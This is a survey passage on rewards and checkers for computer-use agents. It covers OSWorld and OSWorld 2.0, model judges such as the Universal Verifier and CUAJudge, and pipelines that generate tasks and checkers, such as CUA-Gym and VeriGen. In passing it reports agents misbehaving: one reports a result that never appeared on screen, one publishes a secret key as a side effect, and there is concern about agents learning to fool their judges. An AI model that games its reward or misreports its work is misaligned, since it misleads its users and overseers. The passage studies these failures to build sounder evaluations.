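Scoring can also go wrong on the 30 impossible tasks, where the right answer is FAIL. Lu and colleagues noticed that the software running some earlier tests had replaced an agent's last action with FAIL whenever the agent ran out of steps. The checker worked as intended, but because of this replacement it gave credit on the impossible tasks to agents that were merely stuck. Without the replacement, UI-TARS-1.5 scored 18.2% instead of 23.5%.

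The leading agents now score above the 72.4% that people achieved in the original study. Those people were computer science students who had not used the software before, and they attempted the tasks before the repairs, so the comparison does not show that the agents outperform skilled users.

### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026 with 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for a task in the first OSWorld. In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank records and recovering an employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. The benchmark hosts its own imitations of 31 web services,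 and a language model with limited knowledge of the task plays the user.

The writers divided the result of each task into checkpoints, 27 on average. The checkers test all of them in the final state, without requiring a particular order. Most checkpoints are program checks, but a model judge uses a list of yes-or-no questions to assess things like whether an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. A coding agent wrote tests for each checker. Two people who had not designed the task completed it from start to finish, and several leading agents then attempted it to expose loopholes.

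For some tasks, the writers added separate checks for harmful side effects. In one case, an agent uploaded a code repository but published a secret key with it. A checker that tested only the upload would give that attempt full reward.

The benchmark reports two measures. Full completion is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average credit earned for checkpoints. These were the results at release with a limit of 500 steps:

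| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Model cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
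| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finishes fewer tasks, so their order depends on the measure. Full completion is hard with so many checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would finish only a quarter of its tasks. In practice, failed checkpoints cluster within tasks more than this calculation assumes. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on average on the tasks it didn't finish. Every model that the paper plotted by task length had a full completion rate of zero on workflows that take people more than 163 minutes.

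Few later results allow a direct comparison. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on 3 September that the official board had not changed since 25 June. Yutori adds a partial score of 45.5% for its own Navigator n2, just below GPT-5.5's 46.7%, both with a limit of 150 steps. Neither partial score is comparable with the 20.6%, which measures full completion. Epoch AI charts only full completion, for runs of 500 steps, and keeps the partial scores separately.

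*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an August paper on agents for long tasks, ran OSWorld 2.0 with a command line as well as the graphical interface. It also used qwen3.7-plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, whereas the official runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as user and judge. Because of these two changes, its scores are not directly comparable with the official ones.

### Near-saturation and the supply of reward

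A benchmark close to its maximum score can still separate good agents from bad ones, but it is a poor source of reward for training the best agents. If an agent had an 86% chance of success on every task, all eight attempts in a group would succeed about 30% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups. In practice, an agent with an 86% average almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so it learns nothing from an even larger share of groups. Such an agent would fail only about 50 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and on some of those the checker may be wrong. Training hard on tasks with faulty checkers would reward the agent for satisfying the checker's mistakes.

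Weaker agents can still learn from the same tasks. OSWorld worked as a training set for Lu's 7-billion-parameter model in 2025 because the model failed most attempts but succeeded on some. Checkers can be reused, so developers of small models can keep training on OSWorld, but it then no longer measures how their agents handle unfamiliar tasks.

OSWorld 2.0 has the opposite problem. If only full completion earned a reward, an agent that finishes 4.6% of attempts would, on average, fail every attempt in at least 69% of groups of eight. Partial credit would produce different rewards within many of those groups, but an agent could then improve its reward for a long time without finishing more tasks. At the costs in the paper, a single training pass with eight attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of the 108 tasks would cost about $62,500. Training on the tasks would also make them useless for testing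 that agent.

Developers of strong agents therefore need a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty, but the OSWorld 2.0 team says that adding tasks to its benchmark is still costly.

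## The case for model judges

With a model judge, a developer can add a training task by writing little more than its instruction, without working out how to read the application's files or writing a new evaluation function. Supporters accept that a judge will sometimes be wrong because they think that, for most software, the alternative is no reward at all.

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) used a language model with web search to list about 16,600 applications that people in the United States use in their jobs. Only about 3,400 met their conditions for running in a sandbox, an isolated copy that researchers control. The program had to be free, have a graphical interface, and work without an online account or special hardware. A company could buy licences for some of the other 13,200, but if an application keeps its records on the vendor's servers, an outside checker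 usually can't read them.

A model judge needs only screenshots and a list of the agent's actions, which are available even for live websites and closed software. It can also score results that appear only on the screen. One Gym-Anything task asks the agent to look up in a medical phone app how the cancer drug dabrafenib interacts with the antifungal ketoconazole, and leave the answer on display. The agent produces no document that a program could open afterwards.

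Judges can also score old attempts whose environment is unavailable. Android in the Wild is a dataset of 715,142 recordings of people using phones, but its makers never released the phone emulator they used. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators found about 36% of a sample of these recordings to be failures, in which people had stopped early, done the wrong task or got its details wrong. A judge could screen the remaining recordings from their screenshots, but a checker could not, because it would need to inspect the phone itself.

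### What a judge sees and returns

Pan and colleagues define a judge as a function, r = evaluate(x, a, s), where x is the instruction, a is the sequence of actions as text and s is the sequence of screenshots. The judge can score the whole attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. It can also score each step, giving 1 if the action completed the task, a fixed value of zero or more if it made progress, and a negative value if it contributed nothing. Step scores allow training to treat one bad save differently from nineteen sensible actions in the same attempt, whereas GRPO treats them all alike.

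In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues showed the judge only the last screenshot, along with the instruction and the actions. Adding earlier screenshots did not improve the verdicts, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly.

They tried two designs. In one, the vision-language model GPT-4V judged the screenshot directly. In the other, a small vision-language model described the screenshot, and a text-only model reasoned from the description. They did not show the instruction to the model that wrote the descriptions, because when it was given the task, it was more likely to describe things that would have completed the task but were not on the screen.

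A developer can use a judge's verdicts as rewards or as a filter. In GRPO, the verdicts on eight attempts replace the rewards r_1 to r_8. As a filter, the verdicts select attempts for a model to imitate, as checkers did for Wang and colleagues. A judge that rejects many good attempts can still work as a filter, because the developer loses only the compute spent on those attempts. Accepting failed attempts is worse, because the model learns to copy them.

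### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Pan and colleagues tested the filter on Apple's iOS, for which they had no benchmark environment or public training data. They wrote 132 tasks, ran an existing agent on 80 of them and used a judge to select the useful steps from 737 attempts. On the other 52 tasks, which served as the test, the agent completed 8 before training, 11 after training on its unfiltered attempts and 14 after training on the filtered steps. The result was clearer in a larger experiment on Android, where an agent completed 15 of 96 tasks before training, about 19 after unfiltered training and 26 after filtered training.

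The judges agreed with human verdicts on up to 92.9% of Android attempts and with WebArena's hand-written checkers on up to 82.1% of WebArena attempts. But the agent succeeded on only about 15% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that rejected every attempt, which would be useless for training, would have agreed with the checkers more often than these judges did, about 85% of the time.

Several of the same researchers then used a judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. For *DigiRL* (2024), they ran up to 64 Android emulators at once and scored attempts with a vision-language model that differed from human judgement by 2.8% on average. The trained agent completed 67.2% of its test tasks, compared with 38.5% for the best earlier agent.

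WebRL, also from 2024, applied the idea to websites. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), WebRL used its own outcome reward model, which predicts whether a whole attempt succeeded, in a curriculum that changed as the agent improved. The agent could then also learn from its unsuccessful attempts.

### Checklists in Gym-Anything

Aggarwal and colleagues use a judge to score a collection of 12,103 tasks in 200 applications, which range from office programs to tools for astronomy and forensics. Wang and colleagues' comparison gives smaller figures, which may cover only part of the collection.

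Their judge receives information that the agent does not. Each environment has scripts that install the software and load its data, and these scripts often contain or imply the right answer. A coding agent extracts these facts and gives them to the judge as "privileged information". In one task, the agent must add up the October 2023 flight times of an operator called SkyHigh Surveyors and save the total. The scripts create a 45-minute flight and a 90-minute flight, plus distractors from other operators and months. The judge is therefore given 135 minutes as the correct total and told to accept anything from 133 to 137.

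The judge then answers yes or no to each item on a weighted checklist, such as whether the agent found the operator's flights or saved the correct total. The score is the sum of the weights of the completed items. A second checklist covers shortcuts, such as editing a data file directly when the task requires the application. If the agent fails any item on this second list, the whole score becomes zero.

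The second checklist can catch behaviour that a checker reading only the final report would miss. In a task with Epi Info, a statistics program for epidemiologists, the agent mistyped a parameter and the program displayed a wrong result. But the agent reported the correct number, which had never appeared on the screen. The judge gave the attempt a zero. Across about 3,000 attempts, the shortcut checks flagged 21 high-scoring attempts, and Aggarwal and colleagues confirmed 15 of them.

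On 60 attempts by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the checklist judge agreed with people 93.3% of the time. A model that gave a single verdict without a checklist agreed 81.7% of the time. Model-written scripts that checked the end state agreed only 43.3% of the time, mainly because they failed to parse the data. The comparison provides little evidence about hand-written checkers, which Aggarwal and colleagues think could be more dependable than their judge.

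A strong model, Kimi K2.5, had up to four tries at each training task, and about 2,000 of the attempts that the judge marked successful were used to train a model with 2 billion parameters by imitation. The smaller model then fully completed 4.4% of the test tasks, up from 1.6%. The same kind of judge scored the test, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the training data and the result. The method also needs setup scripts to extract answers from, which live websites don't provide.

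### Training without human data

In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a judge as the only source of reward and tested the resulting agents with other people's checkers. Their method, ACuRL, adapts an agent to one application at a time. The agent first explores the application and looks through documents collected from the web. GPT-5 then writes 256 tasks based on what the agent saw, and the agent trains on them with GRPO. After each round, GPT-5 makes the easy tasks harder and breaks the hardest ones into smaller tasks.

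The judge, CUAJudge, runs on the cheaper GPT-5-mini and returns 1 or 0. It first extracts the key requirements from the instruction and selects the relevant screenshots. It also compares the environment's first and last states, because many desktop tasks consist of changing a document. For each requirement, it must cite the screenshots and actions that support its decision.

Success rates in the target applications rose by 3 to 29 percentage points on existing benchmarks, which use rule-based checkers. One agent's success rate rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, and from 10.8% to 28.0% in KAlgebra, a mathematics program it had probably never encountered in training. CUAJudge had no part in the final scoring, so these gains are good evidence that training on a judge's verdicts can improve an agent's ability to complete tasks.

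The Impress agent also scored higher when Xue and colleagues generated new tasks for each round of training. It reached 40.7% with new tasks, but when it trained only on the first round's tasks, its score peaked at 34.2% and then fell to 32.6%. Human reviewers considered 94% of a sample of 144 generated tasks valid, and nobody had to write checkers for them.

A common worry is that an agent will learn to fool its judge. Xue and colleagues compared CUAJudge's verdicts with human ones on 96 attempts from each of three rounds. People agreed that 98.0% of the attempts the judge accepted were successful in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third. Agreement did not decline steadily, although longer training would give an agent more chances to find a weakness.

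### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate of these judges, the Universal Verifier. It was built mainly at Microsoft Research and assesses attempts at web tasks in several stages.

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, from the instruction alone.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the most relevant few for each.
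3. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots and compares the rubric's assumptions with what the agent actually encountered.
4. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and statements alone, and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may reveal that the agent made something up.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for.
6. It decides separately whether the user's goal was achieved, and lists where the attempt went wrong.

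The first stage matters most, because later stages can't easily repair a bad rubric. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement to better rubrics. An early version of the judge often added requirements the user hadn't requested. For a task about finding a concert and then songs by its performers, it required a ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. A good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With those criteria removed and the rest reorganised, the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The early version also wrote and scored the rubric in one step, which led it to choose criteria the agent had already met.

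The criteria must not overlap, or the agent loses points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the person with the longest surname among the members of two bands. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for that choice but not on the next criterion, because it correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth.

Some criteria count only if a condition holds. For example, a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight between two cities, and adds that there may be no such flight. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights exist and 4 for the price. An agent that earns 2, 7 and 1 points respectively scores 10/13, or 0.77. If no direct flight existed, the price criterion would be excluded from both the points earned and the points possible, and the agent would score 9/9.

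This fraction is the process score, which measures how well the agent did with what it could control. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product, reaches a login page it has no password for and reports this gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. An agent that gives up after one try, or claims something the screenshots contradict, loses process points as well because it could have avoided the failure. In training on live sites, an outcome reward alone would penalize an agent for being blocked.

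Someone still has to decide what a reasonable user wants. Rosset and colleagues assume that rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable but that buying an unrequested warranty is not. Whoever writes a checker faces similar questions for each task, whereas whoever designs a judge can settle many of them once for all tasks.

The screenshot stage is meant to catch small errors deep in a long attempt. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had visited was 2.8%. But the Universal Verifier makes 65 model calls to judge a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, so a group of eight such attempts would require 520.

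### How closely it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested three judges on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people per attempt. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer.

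They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0, however rare success is, and perfect agreement gives 1. The table gives false positives as a share of the failed attempts and false negatives as a share of the successful ones. All the figures are for outcome judgments.

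| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 attempts | False positives | False negatives | Kappa, 106 attempts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
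| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failures than the original versions of the older judges. Giving those judges the same newer model narrows the gap, but their kappa is still much lower, so the design seems to matter as well as the model. Changing the judge can roughly halve a benchmark score. WebVoyager's own judge credited Fara-7B with success on 74.6% of that benchmark's tasks, while the Universal Verifier credited it with 37.9%.

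The paper also mentions a kappa of about 0.7, but that was the peak during development, on the same 140 attempts the designers were using to revise the judge. Repeated runs with identical prompts ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. The 106 attempts are a better test because the designers did not tune the judge on them.

Even there, a false positive rate of 8% means that more than a third of the attempts the judge accepted were false successes. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 attempts succeeded, and that the judge would have accepted roughly 12 of those and 7 of the 88 failures. On the 140 attempts, where more than half succeeded, the same calculation gives about 55 correct acceptances and one false one. A developer using the judge as a filter should therefore expect cleaner data from an agent that already succeeds often.

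Rosset and colleagues claim that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 0.58 agreement figure uses labels from annotators who had already seen the judge's verdict and reasoning. Before they saw these, kappa was 0.39 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.57 among the annotators themselves. Annotators then changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the judge.

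The annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. But they may also have missed real mistakes at first, and one annotator gave examples. In one, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. It set the filters correctly but picked a car that wasn't the cheapest in the visible results. If both annotators had missed the cheaper car, the blind labels would count the judge's rejection as an error. The true level of agreement is probably between the two figures, and fresh annotators who checked only the disputed evidence could narrow it down.

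### What tests on websites leave open

One small agent made all 246 attempts, all on websites. Web tasks suit a judge because a page usually shows what the judge needs to check, such as the filter the agent applied or the item in the cart. Xue and colleagues note that desktop tasks more often depend on a program's internal state, such as saved cookies, which a judge can see only if the agent displayed them.

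CUAJudge's desktop results vary a lot between agents. In a comparison with the benchmark's checkers on 1,444 OSWorld attempts, the checkers confirmed 82.1% of the successes that CUAJudge reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 42.1% of those it reported for OpenAI's o3, even though overall agreement was higher for o3 (89.4% against 85.9%). Some of the disagreements may be due to checker errors, but a developer who kept only the o3 attempts that CUAJudge marked as successful could end up with mostly false successes.

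### The reply to the charge of unreliability

Supporters of judges can concede these numbers, because part of their argument is that anyone with a set of labelled attempts can measure a judge, change it and measure it again. Rosset and colleagues raised a judge's kappa from near zero to about 0.7 in 32 experiments over three weeks. An improvement to a judge applies to every task it scores, whereas a repair to a checker often helps only one.

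Some of this work can be automated. Rosset and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the judge's code and design principles, but not its prompts. In about a day, Opus built a version whose kappa levelled off at about 0.55. It made many small corrections but missed the larger ideas, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. When Opus started from the human expert's best version, it improved that version.

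Developers can also choose a judge model by the kind of errors it makes. With the same rubrics, GPT-5.1 had the highest kappa, 0.74, but accepted 12% of failed attempts. GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.68 and accepted none. Someone filtering imitation data would probably choose GPT-5.2, even though it rejected more than a quarter of the successful attempts.

In *building verifiers for computer use agents*, Browserbase, which supplied the outside annotators, already offers the Universal Verifier for generating rewards during training. But Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent with it, so its value as a reward is still inferred from how well its judgments match people's.

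## The case for generating tasks, environments and checkers together

Supporters of automatic generation think developers don't have to choose between accurate checkers for a few applications and unreliable judges for many. They think coding agents, which are language models that write, run and debug programs, can now do the expert work that checkers require. A coding agent can write one script to prepare a workbook and another to inspect it afterwards. If no suitable application is available, it can build an imitation. The reward still comes from a program that reads exact state, but the number of such programs depends on the computing budget instead of expert hours.

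Wang and colleagues report that each accepted task in CUA-Gym cost about $0.43, of which $0.11 went to model calls and $0.32 to rented virtual machines. All 32,112 tasks therefore cost roughly $14,000. These figures exclude the work of designing the pipeline. They also seem to exclude the trial runs described below, because the 10,000 input tokens counted per task are too few for an agent that works through dozens of screenshots. But even at ten times the price, a generated task would cost far less than the almost five hours of skilled work that each OSWorld task took.

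### How CUA-Gym produces a task

The pipeline starts with a list of what each application can do. For the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, a model uses documentation and web research to compile a tree with 147 end points, such as conditional formatting and text wrapping. A model with a different prompt then writes tasks in three passes. The first covers the whole tree, the second fills gaps, and the third adds unusual cases and combinations of applications. Software rejects task instructions that are too similar to existing ones.

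Each task has an instruction that the agent sees and a context that it doesn't. The context describes the required starting files and settings, the correct result, and anything else the scripts need.

In one published task, the agent works from a five-page PDF with 50 expense entries in six currencies. It must copy the entries into a spreadsheet, recalculate each dollar amount, mark in yellow the rows where the PDF is wrong by more than a cent, total the amounts by currency and draw a pie chart.

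1. An Orchestrator, an agent that coordinates the others and writes no scripts itself, starts two virtual machines.
2. A Generator writes a setup script and runs it on one machine to create the starting state. Here the script produces the PDF and opens it alongside an empty spreadsheet. It puts deliberate errors in six entries. For example, €45,000 at a rate of 1.0842 is $48,789.00, but the PDF gives $48,789.05.
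3. The Generator writes another script that builds the golden state on the other machine. This script uses a Python library to write the finished workbook directly, without touching the spreadsheet program's menus.
4. A separate agent, the Discriminator, divides the task into parts and writes the checker. The expense checker gives 0.20 for the entries and headings, 0.15 for the recalculated amounts, 0.15 for a column of discrepancies, 0.20 for six yellow rows, 0.15 for the currency totals and 0.15 for the pie chart.
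5. The Orchestrator tests five conditions. The setup script and the golden-state script must each run without errors, the checker must return 1.0 on the golden state and 0.0 on the starting state, and its code must contain no forbidden shortcuts.
6. If a condition fails, the Discriminator reports the problem, the Generator revises its scripts, and they try again.

The pipeline drops a task after five unsuccessful rounds. Wang and colleagues say that most dropped tasks have ambiguous or impossible instructions, which no change to the scripts would fix.

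The forbidden shortcuts include setting a variable that marks a chart as verified without looking at the chart, and giving points for a file's existence without opening it. Checkers also may not start other programs, because Wang and colleagues consider the results hard to reproduce and easy to fake. A CUA-Gym checker therefore can't start a spreadsheet program to test the agent's formulas on new figures, as the better of the two sales commission checkers described earlier had to do.

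A checker can't always read the formulas' results from the file either. The library that writes the golden workbook doesn't calculate formulas, so the workbook contains no results until someone opens it in a spreadsheet program. A checker that compared results could therefore reject the golden state. This is probably why the employee-ID checker compared the text of the formulas instead.

### Why the builder doesn't write the checker

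Wang and colleagues argue that when one agent both builds the golden state and writes the checker, the checker tends to repeat the construction instead of testing whether the task was done. In their example of this problem, the task is to add two scenarios (alternative sets of values that a user can switch between) to a workbook. The optimistic scenario should begin with 650,000 and the pessimistic one with 350,000. In the first round, the Generator gave both scenarios the pessimistic values.

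The Discriminator had taken the correct values from the task description. Its checker gave the golden state 0.30 for the scenarios' names and 0.35 for the pessimistic values, but nothing for the optimistic ones. The total was 0.65 instead of 1.0, so the task failed, and the Generator corrected the values in the second round.

A single agent could easily have used the same faulty list of numbers in both scripts. The checker would then have returned 1.0 on the faulty workbook and 0.0 on the starting workbook, and the task would have met all five conditions. In training, the checker would have rewarded agents for entering pessimistic figures under an optimistic heading.

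Wang and colleagues saw related problems in early prototypes, where the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts and sometimes wrote checkers that awarded points without inspecting anything. In the finished pipeline, the two agents run as separate processes with separate folders, and the Discriminator cannot read the scripts.

Despite this barrier, the Generator and Discriminator still have a lot in common. The Discriminator can inspect the state of both machines, including the golden state that its checker must accept. It also receives the same context as the Generator, so if that context describes the correct result with a wrong figure, both agents would receive the error and it would cause no disagreement. Both agents normally run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they could misread an unclear instruction in the same way.

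In one small example from the expense task, the scripts match each other but not the instruction. The instruction specifies a file called global_expenses.xlsx, but the Generator saved the golden workbook under the task's internal ID. The checker looks for the internal ID first and then for the requested name, so the golden state scores 1.0 even though its file has the wrong name. The mismatch is harmless here because an agent that uses the right name can also score 1.0. The five conditions would have accepted the task even if the mismatch had done harm, because they don't test either script against the instruction.

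### The model vote and the trial runs

The loop can't detect an unclear instruction or a task that no agent could complete, so Wang and colleagues apply two filters to every task that passes it.

Several models from different families first review the task. They may reject it or reword the instruction, but they can't change the scripts. A task needs a majority of votes to continue, and a tie counts as a rejection. About 3,100 tasks failed this vote.

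Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the remaining tasks several times. The checker scores each attempt, and so does a model judge that is given the final screenshot and a list of criteria. If their average scores differ too much, the task goes back to the Discriminator to have its checker improved. The pipeline removes a task if both scores are zero on every attempt, and keeps only some of the tasks that Claude solves immediately. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks. About 88% of the tasks that had passed the loop remained after both filters.

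The trial runs are needed because a script builds the golden state. This proves that the finished workbook can exist, but not that anyone can produce it with a mouse and keyboard.

However, the pipeline can't distinguish tasks that are too hard for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from impossible ones, so it removes both. This matters little for the smaller models that Wang and colleagues trained. But a developer whose agent is already better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need a stronger model for the trials. Otherwise, the set would contain few tasks that are difficult but achievable for that agent.

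The filters also seem to be looser than the task-writing prompt, which forbids tasks that tell the agent which function to use or need only a single formula. The employee-ID task names the function TEXT and asks for one formula copied down a column, yet it is one of the four tasks that Wang and colleagues chose to present in full.

### The 94 mock applications

Task generation can only cover software that a program can set up and reset. To extend that range to the web, Wang and colleagues had coding agents build 94 mock applications. They chose which applications to build using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and data from the Anthropic Economic Index on how often people use different kinds of software. The mocks include imitations of products such as Slack, Gmail, Jira and Salesforce, a medical records system and a California tax site. The public release uses generic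 names and omits logos and brand colours.

Three agents work on each mock. The Plan Agent studies the real product and writes a specification of its screens, features and data. The Dev Agent writes the application. The Web Agent opens it in a browser, tries every button and field, and reports anything that doesn't match the specification. The Dev Agent then makes repairs, and the cycle repeats until the reports contain no serious faults. A mock that still has serious faults after a fixed number of rounds is left out of the collection. The average mock has about 6,100 lines of code and 15 page layouts.

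A setup script can load a complete starting state into a mock, a technique that Wang and colleagues call state injection. For example, different scripts can start the same mail application with an empty inbox, several threads about a project deadline, or a large backlog. A developer can therefore create a new task for an existing mock by writing new data, without changing the application code.

Every attempt also has its own session number, and the mock keeps each session's data separate, so many agents can use one running copy at once without seeing each other's changes. If one agent deletes an email, it is still there for the others.

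At the end of an attempt, the checker reads the mock's initial state, its current state and a list of the differences. This is much simpler than working out how to read the state of a desktop program. In one task, an online shop sells a T-shirt, a wallet, a pair of shoes and a mug. The agent must move the T-shirt and the mug to a new vendor called UnifiedBrands, add a sentence to their descriptions and leave the other two products unchanged. A checker can compare all four products before and after, so it can detect unwanted changes as easily as the requested ones.

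The mocks make up 94 of CUA-Gym's 110 environments but supply a small share of its tasks. The categories that appear to involve the web contain about 4,400 of the 32,112 tasks, an average of fewer than 50 per mock. Spreadsheets, documents, presentations, software engineering and system administration account for 84% of all tasks. Wang and colleagues' sampling rules include a minimum of 1,000 tasks per application, but 110 environments would then need at least 110,000 tasks. The number of environments therefore makes CUA-Gym's coverage look more even than it is, although state injection should make it easy to add tasks for the environments that have few.

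### VeriGen tests a task by trying it

VeriGen is the task generator in ScaleCUA, which Lv and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI published in July 2026. (An earlier, different project is also called ScaleCUA, so results under that name may refer to either.)

VeriGen splits the work differently from CUA-Gym. An agent called the proposer reads documents about an application, explores a running copy, and writes both the task and its reward program. Another agent, the judger, assesses whether the instruction is clear and the program's logic makes sense. A third agent performs actions in the live environment and watches what changes, to test whether the goal is reachable and whether the reward program scores the outcome correctly. Lv and colleagues call this agent the checker, although it does not provide the reward during training. The pipeline combines the agents' reports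 and decides whether to send the task back for another round.

In VeriGen, one agent writes both the task and its reward program, which is close to what Wang and colleagues warn against. As safeguards, VeriGen uses independent review and dry runs, in which an agent attempts the task. Unlike a scripted golden state, a dry run tests the reward program on a state that an agent reached through the interface, so it might reveal that the real application saves a setting in an unexpected place. However, the agent has to be competent enough to complete the task, or at least to get close.

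Lv and colleagues measured what the review stages contribute by removing them one at a time. With the full pipeline, 94.5% of the reward programs would run. The figure fell to 62.3% without the reviewing model, 78.1% without the agent that makes repairs, and 86.2% without a set of fixed validation rules. Review therefore removes many broken programs, but a program that runs can still give the wrong score.

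### Verifiable tasks and trainable tasks

Lv and colleagues describe all of VeriGen's more than 24,000 tasks as verifiable in their summary, but as candidates in their analysis. Nearly 3,000 of them, or about one in eight, passed every filter and entered the pool for reinforcement learning.

A task is verifiable if a program can score the result. To be useful for training, it must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, however accurate the checker is. A task that is too hard now may be ideal for a better agent, or for the same agent after another week of training.

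VeriGen's 3,000 tasks and CUA-Gym's 32,112 are not comparable because VeriGen selects tasks using the success rates of the model being trained, while CUA-Gym's trial runs use Claude. Those runs show that a strong model can complete each task at least in part. A developer with a much weaker agent would probably have to discard many CUA-Gym tasks after measuring that agent's success rate on them.

VeriGen also turns earlier attempts into new tasks. If the agent failed, the pipeline looks for the agent's first mistake and divides the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and reward program. For the expense task, this could produce an easier task that starts with all 50 entries already in the spreadsheet and requires only the currency totals.

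If the agent succeeded at a task, VeriGen combines it with similar ones, such as other edits to the same spreadsheet, into a single longer task. It also combines their reward programs, so errors can accumulate. If three programs were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time.

### OpenComputer builds state readers before tasks

In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues first have a coding agent list the parts of an application's state that a program could inspect, such as its documents, settings, history and plugins, and find the best way to access each one. The agent then writes small commands that each read or test one thing and return the answer in a fixed format. For a browser, one command might list the open tabs and another might test whether a certain bookmark exists.

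The agent also writes documentation and a test plan. It tests the commands on the real application in both correct and incorrect states, including when a file is missing or the application is closed. Commands that fail are repaired and retested. A strong agent then attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and further repairs may follow if the commands' results differ from a model's verdict on those attempts.

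Task generation begins only after this. The model that proposes tasks isn't given the list of commands, because Wei and colleagues didn't want it to favour whatever was easy to check. The pipeline matches each proposal to existing commands. If a result can be inspected but no existing command does so, the coding agent adds one. The pipeline then creates the files and settings the task needs.

The readers for the 33 applications have about 580 commands in total, an average of 17.7 each. The 1,000 tasks average 6.9 checks each, so a command serves about 12 checks on average. This sharing makes it worthwhile to test each command carefully, since one repair can correct many tasks. It also lets a mistake affect many tasks. If a reader looks for photo tags in the wrong database, as the darktable checker did, it will misjudge every task that depends on those tags. CUA-Gym writes a new checker for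 each task, so a mistake is more likely to stay within that task, but the same kind of mistake can recur in other checkers.

CUA-Gym reduces this repetition by giving both of its agents a file of lessons for each application. For example, the LibreOffice Calc file includes a warning that setting one property to "False" makes a drop-down arrow visible, although the property's name suggests the opposite.

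| | CUA-Gym | VeriGen | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents write the program that reads the state | After the task description, for each task | Together with each task | Before the tasks, for each application |
| Who writes it | An agent that cannot see the setup scripts | The agent that also proposes the task | A coding agent, which adds commands later if a task needs them |
| Main test | The golden state must score 1.0 and the starting state 0.0 | One agent reviews the logic and another tries the task | Tests on correct and incorrect states, then trial tasks |
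| Further selection | A vote by several models, then attempts by Claude | Success rates of the model in training | Filters for difficulty and for whether a program can inspect the result |

None of these projects compares its design with the others on the same applications, so it is unclear which order of work produces the most accurate rewards.

### Other generators for the web

Web applications are easier to generate than desktop software because a coding agent can write the whole application and choose where it stores its state. Several projects do this in different ways.

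Wei and colleagues report that GUI-Genesis reconstructs mobile apps as lightweight web environments, one for each task, with rewards written in code. Each environment needs to support only what its task requires, which keeps it simple, but the agent may see little of the clutter and irrelevant features of a real product.

InfiniteWeb uses test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then write code until it passes them. The tests come from the tasks that the finished website should support, so the generator has a clear standard for deciding when the site works, at least for those tasks.

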